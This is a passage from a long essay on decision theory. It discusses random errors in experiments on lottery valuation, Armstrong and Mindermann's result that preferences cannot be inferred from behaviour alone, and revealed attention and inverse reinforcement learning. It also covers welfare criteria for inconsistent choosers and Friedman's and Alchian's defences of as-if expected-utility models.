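Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. Simonsohn explains their case on the blog Data Colada. Before the task, subjects answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about the corresponding mirror, and 75% made at least one mistake. Among the 25% who made none, the median valuation of each mirror was equal or close to its average payoff, while the median valuations of lotteries followed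 the familiar pattern. Overall, 21% of subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

Careless answers can produce the same pattern. Suppose 70% of people value everything at its average payoff, while the other 30% give random answers spread evenly between $0 and $25. The mean valuation of a mirror worth $2.50 is then 0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $5.50, and the mean for one worth $22.50 is $19.50. People as a group appear to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, although no individual has this tendency. The median stays at the correct value in both cases.

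Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result depends on their choice of the median. Even among subjects who made no mistakes on the questions, the mean valuations of mirrors differed from the correct ones in the usual direction in every task he analysed. About 75% of the deviations went that way, and errors in mirrors still predicted errors in lotteries. He adds that the questions were meant to teach subjects the rules, and that subjects made far fewer mistakes as they went along. The median also showed the pattern among subjects who made only one or two mistakes.

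These replies show that the pattern in mirrors doesn't come only from people who failed the questions, but careless answers could still be its source. For a mirror worth $2.50, a random answer between nothing and $25 would be too high nine times out of ten, so most errors should go in the same direction. Someone who answers carelessly about lotteries is also likely to do so about mirrors, which would produce a correlation between the two sets of answers.

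Part of the disagreement is about what to call these errors. Simonsohn calls them measurement error, while Oprea attributes them to complexity. Both may be right, since a person who finds a task too hard may well answer almost at random. The substantive question is how common such errors were in earlier, simpler experiments. Few answers in those experiments were incoherent, which is a good reason to doubt that such errors account for most of the pattern they found.

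A simple choice between two options is a better test, because random answers push the results towards an even split and can't produce the pattern by themselves. The evidence from such choices conflicts. According to Oprea's original paper, Ferdinand Vieider found that people chose almost identically between mirrors and between lotteries. Wu found large differences in a later experiment. His subjects took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the boxes were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. But only about half of them took the gamble with a 10% chance of winning, fewer than one would expect from prospect theory.

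### Adding complexity to expected utility

Some economists now include complexity in the model. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) gives a lottery p the value

V(p) = E_p[u] − λ C(p)

where E_p[u] is its expected utility, C(p) measures its complexity and λ is how much the person dislikes complexity. Such a person can violate independence. Suppose two lotteries each have an expected utility of 10 and a complexity of 1, while a coin toss between them has a complexity of 3. If λ = 1, she values each lottery at 9 but the coin toss at only 7. Under the independence axiom, she should be indifferent among all three.

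As with utilities that are free to change, the formula is helpful only if we can measure complexity without looking at the choices it is supposed to explain. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) applies different measures of complexity to insurance with a deductible and to event splitting, such as describing a 20% chance of a prize as two separate 10% chances. The measures give different predictions in these cases, so an economist needs evidence about what people find difficult.

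### What it would take to derive the axioms

Each of the three accounts of how people choose yields expected utility only under particular conditions. A person who accumulates evidence must attend to outcomes in proportion to their probabilities and take long enough for errors to average out. Normalization must rescale all the options equally, and the values it rescales must already be expected utilities. A person who perceives amounts noisily must know the probabilities accurately, and her perception must stay equally precise. Grafen's proofs similarly gave biologists a list of conditions to check. However, psychologists have measured conditions like these mostly in laboratories, where experimenters state every prize and probability.

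The accounts are also compatible. A person might perceive amounts imprecisely, compare them across options and accumulate the results until one option is ahead. No one has established how much each process contributes to an ordinary decision such as buying insurance, or when people calculate rather than rely on intuition. The evidence that choices are partly random, and that distraction makes them more random, is much stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation.

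All three accounts also make assumptions about what the person wants. Busemeyer and Townsend's theory takes the utilities of outcomes as given, and normalization does the same with the value of each snack. Khaw and colleagues assume that their subjects want more money, which is reasonable for students paid in the experiment. A similar assumption would be harder to justify for a household deciding how much to save, give away or spend on its children.

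## Inferring a person's preferences when the process behind the choices is unknown

Suppose a woman keeps £20,000 in a current account that pays no interest, although her bank also offers a savings account that pays 4%, so she forgoes £800 a year. She may value being able to spend the money immediately, she may never have noticed the savings account, or she may have been meaning to open one for years. Each explanation combines something she wants with a way of deciding, and all of them fit her bank statements.

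Economists usually resolve this by making an assumption about how she decides. If she considers every option and picks the one she likes best, then easy access to her money must be worth at least £800 a year to her. Evidence on how people choose gives us reason to doubt that assumption. But if we drop it without replacing it, we can't infer anything about what she wants from her choices.

### Planners and rewards

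Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in a simple framework in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A *reward function* R represents a person's utilities by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every action she could take in every situation. A *policy* π specifies what she does in each situation. A *planner* p is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes her good sense, biases and bad habits. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

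Suppose she drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

- Her reward is 1 for morning coffee and evening tea and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- Her reward is 0 for everything, and her planner produces coffee in the morning and tea in the evening whatever the reward is.
- Her reward is −1 for morning coffee and evening tea and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the *lowest* reward.

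The first pair is timtyler's construction again. The third is the first with both the planner and the reward negated, and every pair has such a counterpart. If R gives coffee 0.6 and tea 0.2, a perfect maximizer of R takes coffee. Under −R the values are −0.6 and −0.2, so a perfect minimizer of −R also takes coffee. The same holds for planners that make mistakes. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. So a woman who pursues comfort but makes some mistakes behaves exactly like one who hates comfort and is very bad at avoiding it.

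More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. Observing her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

Some ambiguity about rewards, such as their zero point and unit, is harmless. Ambiguity about the planner matters because it can lead someone to act on the wrong reward function and do great harm. Suppose a helper must pull one of two levers for a person and knows only that her rewards lie between −1 and 1. The wrong lever could give her a reward 2 lower than the right one, which is the largest possible loss. If the helper tosses a coin, the expected loss could still be 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt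 and colleagues that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simple explanations, as scientists do when countless theories fit their data, isn't enough to rule out the perverse explanations of a person's choices. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

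Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the woman's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair also reproduces her behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter. We can build the second pair in the list above by using the program for her behaviour as the planner and setting the reward to zero, which might add 100 bits. If a realistic account of her desires and biases takes 1,010,000 bits, then a rule that halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit will make the zero-reward pair 2 to the power 9,900 times as probable as the realistic account.

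The realistic account would be longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it operates. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to classify some of her behaviour as mistaken, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's two questions, respondents differed on which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular division of behaviour into desires and mistakes therefore contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

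Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. They also have to exclude artificial programming languages, since someone could invent one in which the realistic account was a single symbol. But even if the conjecture is false, the realistic account can at best be about as short as the empty one, and its mirror image, with the opposite desires, is never more than a few bits longer than the realistic account.

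Other definitions of simplicity have similar trouble. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the empty account, which runs about as fast as the program for her behaviour. If we required the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, we could still treat her as a perfect maximizer before noon and as acting from habit afterwards, moving the dividing time until the two complexities matched. Fernandez's test, which checks whether a utility model describes behaviour more briefly than a mechanical one, is limited in the same way. It may show that a utility model is worth having, but not that its utilities are what the person wants.

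### Assumptions that would help

To infer a person's preferences, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when she is being foolish.

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones. This excludes the mirror images, but it leads to wrong inferences if people make the same mistake repeatedly. Another assumption is that their mistakes take a few known forms. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as planning too few steps ahead. We could also assume that people choose well under certain conditions. The bank could,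 for example, show the woman both accounts side by side and let her move the money with one click. If we assume that she would make no mistake there, we could infer from her choice whether easy access was worth £800 to her.

Looking inside the planner can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a hand that only four tens could beat. Her opponent, Bob, bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the four tens. Her call fits both explanations, though they give her opposite rewards. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is high or low, and whether she bases that estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner.

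Even then, we would have to be confident that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning. The owner of the betting program could assume this because he knew what its numbers stood for, but nobody has labelled the signals in a human brain in this way.

Evolutionary theory would tell us something about our planners if many human biases were good solutions to problems in ancestral environments, given limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann consider using it to supply the missing assumption but reject the idea, partly because working out the details seems extremely difficult and partly because it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Rayo and Robson's model supports the second objection, because in it an individual's goal differs from evolution's even when everything works as it should.

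### Beliefs and desires of a rational person

The simplest way to specify the planner is to assume that the person is perfectly rational, but philosophers have found that this can still leave her beliefs and desires ambiguous. David Lewis and Donald Davidson imagined a *radical interpreter*, who knows every physical fact about a person, including how she would behave in any circumstances, but not what she believes, wants or means by her words. They hoped the interpreter could work these out by using a representation theorem and taking the resulting probabilities and utilities as her beliefs and desires.

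Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that every existing theorem fails in at least one of three ways:

- *Underdetermination*: the theorem leaves several conflicting accounts of her beliefs.
- *Inapplicability*: its axioms are so demanding that no real person comes close to satisfying them.
- *Inaccessibility*: it requires preferences that the interpreter couldn't discover from physical facts alone.

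Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoids the first problem by taking the probabilities as given. Lewis and Davidson needed to derive the probabilities too, so they relied on a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. Its axioms are relatively undemanding, but under them, if we set the utility of a trivial truth to zero, a person's preferences fix only the product of each proposition's probability and utility.

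Suppose one account of a woman called Karla gives these numbers:

| | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother visits | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| She wins a prize | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Now multiply every probability by 1 + u, where u is the proposition's utility, and divide every utility by the same amount. As long as nothing has a utility of −1 or below, the result is another account of her beliefs and desires:

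| | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother visits | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| She wins a prize | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Both accounts imply the same preferences, because u/(1 + u) always rises with u, so the interpreter could not tell from any choice she might make which account is right. But in the first she thinks the visit is slightly more likely than the prize, while in the second she thinks the prize is much more likely.

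Davidson compared this sort of indeterminacy to the difference between Fahrenheit and Centigrade, but changing the temperature scale never changes which of two days is hotter. Assuming that Karla's utilities have no upper limit would remove the ambiguity, but it would also require that, for anything she considered, there was something she preferred to it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that having beliefs could depend on that. Frank Ramsey's older method, which offers people bets, runs into the third problem because the interpreter would have to describe the bets in words Karla understands before he knows what any of her words mean.

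Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue against the philosophical claim that the physical facts fix what people believe and desire. Economists are in a better position because they can talk to their subjects and, in an experiment, tell them the odds. Outside the laboratory, though, economists often face a mild version of the problem. A household that buys expensive flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread it.

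### What limited attention reveals

An observer may know something about how a person chooses without knowing the whole process. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows how much a modest assumption about attention can help an observer infer preferences. In its model, a person picks her favourite from the options she considers, which may not be all the options available.

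By itself, this is consistent with any choices she makes, so we can't infer her preferences from it, because she may have considered only the option she chose. So they add the condition that removing an option she isn't considering doesn't change which others she considers. They call a pattern of attention that meets this condition an *attention filter*. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results satisfies it, since deleting a result from page two leaves page one unchanged. So does someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers, or who decides sensibly which options are worth the effort of investigating.

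Suppose a woman makes these choices among three laptops, x, y and z:

- from x, y and z, she picks x
- from x and y, she picks x
- from y and z, she picks y
- from x and z, she picks z

In the standard theory, the first choice means that she prefers x to z and the last means that she prefers z to x, so nobody with stable preferences who considers every option could choose this way. Under limited attention, we can still infer that she prefers x to y. Removing y from the full set changed her choice from x to z. If she hadn't been considering y, removing it would have made no difference, so she must have considered y and chosen x over it.

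Her preference between x and z remains open, because two different accounts fit all four choices:

| Laptops on offer | If she prefers z to x to y, she considers | If she prefers x to y to z, she considers |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x and y | all three |
| x, y | both | both |
| y, z | only y | both |
| x, z | both | only z |

Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, the only preferences we can infer from her choices are those we can infer in this way. Whenever removing an option y changes her choice from x to something else, she prefers x to y, and we can chain such conclusions together.

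The conclusions are sometimes surprising. Suppose she picks z from all three laptops, but picks x from x and z, y from y and z, and x from x and y. Removing either x or y changes her choice, so she must prefer z to both, even though she never picks it from a pair. Perhaps z is hard to find, and she searches thoroughly only when she can't easily decide between x and y.

Unlike timtyler's construction, the model can be wrong. If removing y changed her choice from x in one set, and removing x changed her choice from y in another, the model would imply that she prefers x to y and y to x. An observer who found this would have to give up the assumption that she has an attention filter or the assumption that her preference is stable.

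The method reveals nothing if the woman's choices all fit a single ranking, because she might be ignoring everything except the laptop she picks. An observer could then look for other evidence, such as eye-tracking data or a record of the web pages she opened, or could assume that she always considers at least two options. Under that assumption, her choices between pairs reveal her entire ranking. Economists who infer preferences from consistent choices in the usual way make the much stronger assumption that people consider every option.

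### When the assumption about the chooser is wrong

Attention doesn't always work like a filter. A crowded shelf may stop a shopper noticing some of the products. Suppose a shelf holds x, y and z, and she sees only x and buys it. When y is removed, the shelf is less crowded, so she notices z and buys that instead. An observer who assumed an attention filter would conclude that she had considered y and preferred x to it, even though she never saw y and might have liked it best.

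The common assumption of noisy rationality can mislead an observer more badly. In its usual form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Imagine a shopper who prefers peanuts to crisps but takes whatever is at eye level on nine visits out of ten. If the crisps are at eye level, she buys them 90% of the time. The observer infers that she values crisps more than peanuts by log 9, or about 2.2 units, when she actually prefers peanuts. Observing a thousand more visits would make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. An economist makes a similar mistake if he attributes a person's caution about risk to a curved utility function when it comes from noisy perception of sums of money.

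Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of rewards from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models, including perfect and noisy rationality, before an observer who relies on those models draws false conclusions about the person's rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they find that even a slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong reward function.

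One error they study is a mistaken discount rate, which is how much less a person values a benefit for each year it is delayed. Suppose someone is indifferent between a weekend away now and a fortnight away in two years. If each year's delay reduces the value of a holiday by 10%, the fortnight must be worth 1/0.81, or 1.23 times as much to her as the weekend. If each year reduces it by 30%, the fortnight must be worth 1/0.49, or 2.04 times as much. An observer who assumes the wrong rate will therefore misjudge how much she values the longer holiday.

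A wrong model of how a person chooses can lead to large errors, but it may not usually do so, and an observer who needs only a rough ranking may tolerate a fairly poor model. Even when the model is correct, several reward functions may fit the behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore treats this problem together with that of a wrong model.

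An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the mistakes of this kind that a robot can make when it learns from human feedback. Some do no harm on average, but others lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

### Judging what is good for someone who chooses inconsistently

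Governments have to set policy on pensions, taxes and insurance for people whose preferences they can't fully identify. Some economists have therefore looked for a way to judge people's welfare without a theory of how they choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that x is better for a person than y if, roughly, she never chooses y when x is available. They write this as x P* y and say that she *unambiguously chooses* x over y.

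Suppose an employee saves 3% of her pay when her employer's default is 3% and 6% when the default is 6%, but never saves 1% when either 3% or 6% is available. She unambiguously chooses both 3% and 6% over 1%. Her choices between 3% and 6% conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't rank those two.

The relation P* cannot contain a cycle. If a person unambiguously chose x over y, y over z and z over x, she could choose nothing when all three were available, because x would rule out y, y would rule out z, and z would rule out x. So even when someone's choices are quite inconsistent, the criterion always leaves at least one option that no other beats.

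Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whatever process produces them. They don't claim that the criterion uncovers what people really want. Since they aren't trying to infer the reward, they avoid the problem of separating it from the planner.

Bernheim and Rangel still have to decide what counts as the same option on different occasions, as an observer must with "tea when the alternative is coffee". If an option's description included every feature of the situation, no option would ever appear twice, and choices would give a planner no guidance. They suggest asking what would change if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, so its colour belongs to the option. But they treat the default and the moment of decision as *ancillary conditions*, which may affect behaviour but don't affect how good the outcome is. They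 also allow a planner to disregard some choices, for example when the situation confused or manipulated the person, though the planner needs a reason for selecting which choices to disregard.

Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which Bernheim and Rangel's criterion reverses a customer's preference. A supermarket sells four products, and the customer likes t best, then x, then z, then y. She visits only the first aisle, which has room for two products. The shop puts y and z there whenever it has them. It never puts x in the same aisle as y, because both come in big boxes, and it adds t only if there is still space. She therefore never buys x when y is in stock, and she buys y when the shop has only x and y. By the criterion, y is better for her than x.

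The attention method correctly infers her preference between x and y from her choices alone. When all four are in stock, she sees y and z and buys z. When y sells out, she sees z and x and buys x. Her choice changed, so she must have seen y before and preferred z to it. When z sells out too, she sees x and t and buys t, so by the same reasoning she must prefer x to z. She therefore prefers x to y.

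Bernheim and Rangel have a partial defence, because they accepted in an earlier paper that if we know a person believes she is choosing from a different set of options, we should take this into account. But to apply that advice here, an observer would have to know something about how she chooses, namely that she never visits the second aisle. The attention method also depends on such knowledge, since it would fail if her attention didn't work like a filter.

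In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti make a general case for basing welfare judgements on a model of how people choose, while acknowledging that this raises problems of its own. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* compares three candidates for what they say a policymaker needs, a "way to disrespect choice". Under one of the two most prominent, the policymaker respects only choices that stay the same across contexts and times. Under the other, the policymaker respects only choices that people make after rational deliberation. The customer in the supermarket is a problem for the first approach, because she picks y over x whenever those are the only two products in stock.

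In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim later wrote that he no longer fully agreed with all his earlier positions, but he kept the framework he had developed with Rangel as the basis for a broader approach. Rees-Jones writes in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (2024) that researchers increasingly model both what is good for people and the forces that lead them to choose unwisely, such as false beliefs. Dalton argues that in specific circumstances, choice data alone can show where a person's choices depart from her welfare. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes a particular model of how decisions go wrong.

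A deeper objection is that people may have no true preferences for such models to find. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize behavioural economists for treating each person as having an inner rational agent, whose true preferences would appear if psychological faults were removed. If the employee saves at whatever rate is the default, she may have no hidden preference between 3% and 6%. Armstrong and Mindermann's framework also assumes that each person has a reward function, which her planner turns into behaviour, but their theorem doesn't show that people have such a function. The objection is weaker in the savings account example, where we can at least describe what the woman might have overlooked and ask her about it.

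A planner who can't settle which choices reflect the employee's preferences may still have to set a default. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, treat her choices under different conditions rather like the choices of different people. Suppose her choices under either default imply that policy A is worth 6 to her, while policy B is worth 10 according to her choices under one default and 2.5 under the other. If both sets of choices are equally likely to reflect her true preferences, B has the higher average, at 6.25. But a planner who is cautious about such disagreement might average the square roots of these values instead and choose A, which scores about 2.45 compared with 2.37 for B.

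The calculation requires both sets of utilities to be on the same scale. But the unit of each set is arbitrary, so the planner could double every number in one set without contradicting anything the employee had done. If the planner doubled the numbers for the choices that favour A, A would be worth 6 or 12 and B 10 or 5, and A would also have the higher average.

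## Arguments for modelling people by expected utility without a known mechanism

Economists modelled people as maximizers of expected utility before they had a theory of how people choose, and many think such a theory is unnecessary. Some hold that a model only has to predict well. Others argue that competition drives out people who choose badly, or treat utilities as just a summary of choices. Still others argue that expected utility describes how a rational person ought to choose, whatever goes on in her head.

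### Judging a model by its predictions

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of the first view in 1953. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he could judge every angle exactly and solve the equations for the ball's best path. He may say that he just figures it out, but we can still predict his shots by assuming that he does the mathematics, because he wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow get much the same results. Friedman and Leonard Savage had already used the example in a 1948 paper on the utility analysis of risky choices. In 1953 Friedman extended it to firms, which he thought economists could treat as if they knew all their costs and maximized their expected returns.

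Friedman thought it was a mistake to test a model by asking whether its assumptions are realistic. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. He argued that we find out where the formula works by using it, not by asking whether the actual air pressure, 15 pounds per square inch, is close enough to zero.

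But using a model only shows how well it works in similar conditions. Suppose a household consumes 300 units of electricity a month and cuts this to 294 when the price rises by 10%. An economist can easily find a utility function that fits. The household may already have been using as little as it comfortably could, or it may have noticed only a fifth of the price rise, because the bill comes four times a year and nobody reads it closely. The bills fit both explanations. Now the company installs a meter that displays the cost of boiling a kettle. If the first explanation is right, the household will respond to another 10% rise by cutting its use by 2% again, but if the second is right, it may cut its use by 10%.

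Physicists are better placed with the feather because they know how air resistance depends on a body's shape and speed. They can calculate in advance that the simple formula will fail for a feather, and also for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet. Friedman acknowledged this, and he thought a model must include a statement of where it works.

Friedman came even closer to the biologists' position in an example about trees, whose leaves grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. We can also explain the leaves' positions by supposing that leaves grow better, or more of them survive, where there is more sun. Friedman said he preferred this second explanation because it belongs to a theory that covers many more phenomena and has survived many more tests, not because it is more realistic. A biologist gains the same advantage by deriving an animal's behaviour from natural selection.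 So although Friedman's argument allows economists to do without a mechanism, it also gives them a reason to want one.

Craver and Alexandrova (2008), in *No revolution necessary*, argue that neuroeconomics, the study of economic choice through the brain, should look for mechanisms. They reject both the idea that it should replace classical economics and the idea that economists can insulate their subject from facts about psychology and the brain. In their view, neuroeconomics will be worthwhile if it changes how economists think about decisions or how neuroscientists think about the brain mechanisms behind behaviour.

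Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended insulating economics from neuroscience in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They hold that economic models are only about choices. If two models predict different choices, economists can decide between them by observing choices. If the models predict the same choices, the difference between them doesn't matter to economics. On this view, brain scans can't settle anything in either case. Gul and Pesendorfer object to treating evidence from neuroscience as a refutation of an economic model, but they don't object to economists getting ideas from psychology, as the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out.

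Defenders of this approach could answer the electricity example by saying that the two explanations predict different choices, so the company should install a few meters and observe what customers do. That is good advice when there is time, but a government deciding whether to pay for ten million meters could also learn a lot by asking people whether they know what a unit of electricity costs. Their answers wouldn't be choices between goods, but they would help to predict such choices. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because it has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

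### What success in markets is evidence for

Sotala's 2010 post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* argues that utility functions are a good model for a designed AI system, whose makers can choose its objective and want its preferences to be stable, but a bad one for people. Sotala described Busemeyer and Townsend's decision field theory as an alternative.

One reader defended the simple models of microeconomics by listing their successful predictions, for example that rent caps cause shortages, guaranteed crop prices cause surpluses, and subsidies for buyers push prices up. He doubted that decision field theory, which psychologists had tested mainly in artificial laboratory tasks, would do better in the real world. Sotala conceded that it can be useful to think of people as having utility functions, provided we remember that this is a simplification and suits only some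 situations. Another participant called it trivial to predict that people buy less when prices rise, and disputed several other items on the list, including the effects of minimum wages.

The predictions about prices are often right, but they can hold even if nobody maximizes utility. Gary Becker explained why in 1962. Suppose each shopper has £60 to spend on coffee and bread, and picks at random among the combinations that use up the money. On average, shoppers spend £30 on coffee, which buys 6 bags at £5 each but only 5 at £6. Sales fall because some combinations that shoppers could afford before are now too expensive. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder reported a similar result for whole markets. They had computer programs make random offers, barring only trades at a loss, and the programs still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade.

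An economist who correctly predicts the effect of a price cap has learned something about budgets and prices, but much less about what individual buyers maximize. The prediction is even weaker evidence for *expected* utility, since the buyers aren't choosing between gambles. When people choose between gambles, as in Allais's two questions, a utility function for money often predicts their choices wrongly.

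### Adding assumptions until the theory fits

Hodgson (2025) argues in *Altruism and morality* that the predictive success of utility maximization is an illusion, because economists can adjust the theory to fit any behaviour. He mainly criticizes the economist Herbert Gintis, who took part in studies of the ultimatum game in many cultures. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Somebody who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, but players in these studies rarely behaved that way. Gintis concluded that people also care about how well others do, and maximize utility functions that reflect this.

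Hodgson objects that economists can always rescue the theory in this way. If someone picks $4 over $5, economists can suppose that she enjoys losing or likes to see others win.

He is right about the bare claim that people maximize something, since timtyler's construction works for any behaviour. But the assumptions that economists add can be specific enough to fail. Suppose a player's utility is her own money minus α times the amount by which the other player gets more. When £10 is to be divided, she rejects an offer of £2 and accepts an offer of £3. Accepting £2 would have left her £6 behind, so 2 − 6α must be negative and α is above 1/3. Accepting £3 left her £4 behind, so 3 − 4α must be positive and α is below 3/4. If the same utility function applies when £100 is to be divided, she will reject any offer under £20 and accept any offer over £30, so accepting £10 would show that the function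 is wrong.

Hodgson similarly says that all the testable predictions in Becker's work on the family and other social questions depend on assumptions beyond utility maximization. In the ultimatum game too, most of the model's content comes from the assumption about inequality, but we still need maximization to predict what a player will do with £100 from what she does with £10.

Hodgson also dismisses as trivially true the claim that evolution provides a basis for utility maximization, since some utility function will fit whatever behaviour evolves. That objection doesn't apply to Robson's model of animals that gamble over food, where a biologist can find the utilities by counting offspring. Hodgson's worry about policy is more serious. He argues that anyone who designs policies to change people's behaviour without understanding their motives has little basis for predicting the effects. The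 government deciding whether to buy electricity meters would be in that position if it had only the old bills.

### Competition in place of natural selection

Friedman had another reason to trust the as-if model of firms. He thought a firm whose behaviour came close to maximizing returns would prosper and expand, whether it acted from habit, by chance or after careful thought. Other firms would lose money until they closed or somebody rescued them. He called this process natural selection. If he is right, economists do have a generating mechanism that they can study separately from anyone's psychology.

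Armen Alchian had developed the idea in 1950. He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one of the roads has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving a day later, even though the travellers didn't know. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will move too.

Alchian made a weaker claim about competition than Friedman did. A firm must make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible one, and a lucky firm may outlast a well-run one. If all the bakeries in a town waste a tenth of their flour, they can all stay in business until a more careful baker arrives. This resembles Grafen's case of a population whose members all do equally well but could do better.

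For choices under uncertainty, Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved more exact results in 2006. They studied an economy whose traders differ in their beliefs and their patience, under assumptions that include the following:

- Markets are complete, so traders can buy or sell a claim that pays out only if a particular event happens, for every possible event. They can also sell claims on their own future income.
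- The total amount of goods in the economy stays within fixed limits.
- Every trader maximizes expected utility, with later utility discounted, and would give up almost anything to avoid consuming nothing.
- Nobody rules out an event that can actually happen.

In the simplest case, where the same probabilities apply afresh in every period, a trader's long-run fate depends on the score

log β − I

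where β is her discount factor, the weight she gives to utility one period later, and I measures how far her beliefs are from the true probabilities. Traders whose score is below the highest eventually consume almost nothing.

Suppose a fair coin decides each year which goods will be plentiful. Ann gives heads its true probability of 50%, while Ben gives it 60%. For Ben,

I = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

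and for Ann, I is zero. If they are equally patient and both have logarithmic utility, Ben's consumption typically falls by about 2% a year relative to Ann's. After a century, the ratio between them is about an eighth of what it was at the start. But if Ben's discount factor is 0.98 and Ann's is 0.95, his patience is worth 0.031 a year, which is more than his false beliefs cost him. He ends up with nearly everything.

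This theorem doesn't justify expected-utility models of people in the way Grafen's theorems justify them for animals. Blume and Easley assume that all traders maximize expected utility from the beginning, so their theorem can't explain why any of them do. The market also doesn't select a utility function, because under these assumptions a trader's attitude to risk has no effect on whether she survives. An economist therefore couldn't work out her utilities from her survival.

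The assumptions also fit households badly. In complete markets, Ben can lose almost everything because he can bet the income he will earn decades from now. A real household can't sell claims on thirty years of wages, so even if it invests its savings foolishly, it still gets paid next month and keeps buying food. Blume and Easley showed that their conclusions about who survives may fail when markets are incomplete.

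Competition also doesn't affect many of the choices that economists model. A bank that misprices options will soon lose money to other banks, but nobody profits when a family is inconsistent about how much to give to charity. Families that choose badly don't have correspondingly fewer children, and their children may not choose as they did. Alchian stressed that firms also copy their successful rivals and learn by trial and error. Households can do this too, and they probably get better at shopping for food because they do it every week, but they have much less opportunity to learn from their mistakes with mortgages and pensions.

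### Taking preferences to be patterns of choice

Under the behaviouristic interpretation, an expected-utility model describes only what people choose or would choose, so using it doesn't require knowing the mechanism behind those choices. If "she prefers tea to coffee" means only that she chooses tea, or would choose it if both were available, then psychologists can't refute the statement by discovering what goes on in her mind.

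According to Thoma, leaving the causes of choice unspecified is attractive because it lets us use the same theory for any agent that chooses consistently. People act from habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or careful calculation, and about the only thing psychologists agree on is that people choose in different ways in different circumstances. Researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours.

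Most philosophers who write about decision theory prefer the mentalistic interpretation because they want to explain choices in the everyday way, by citing beliefs and desires. Dietrich and List (2012) give an example in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. Franz went to Starbucks and left with a cappuccino because he wanted coffee and believed he could get some there.

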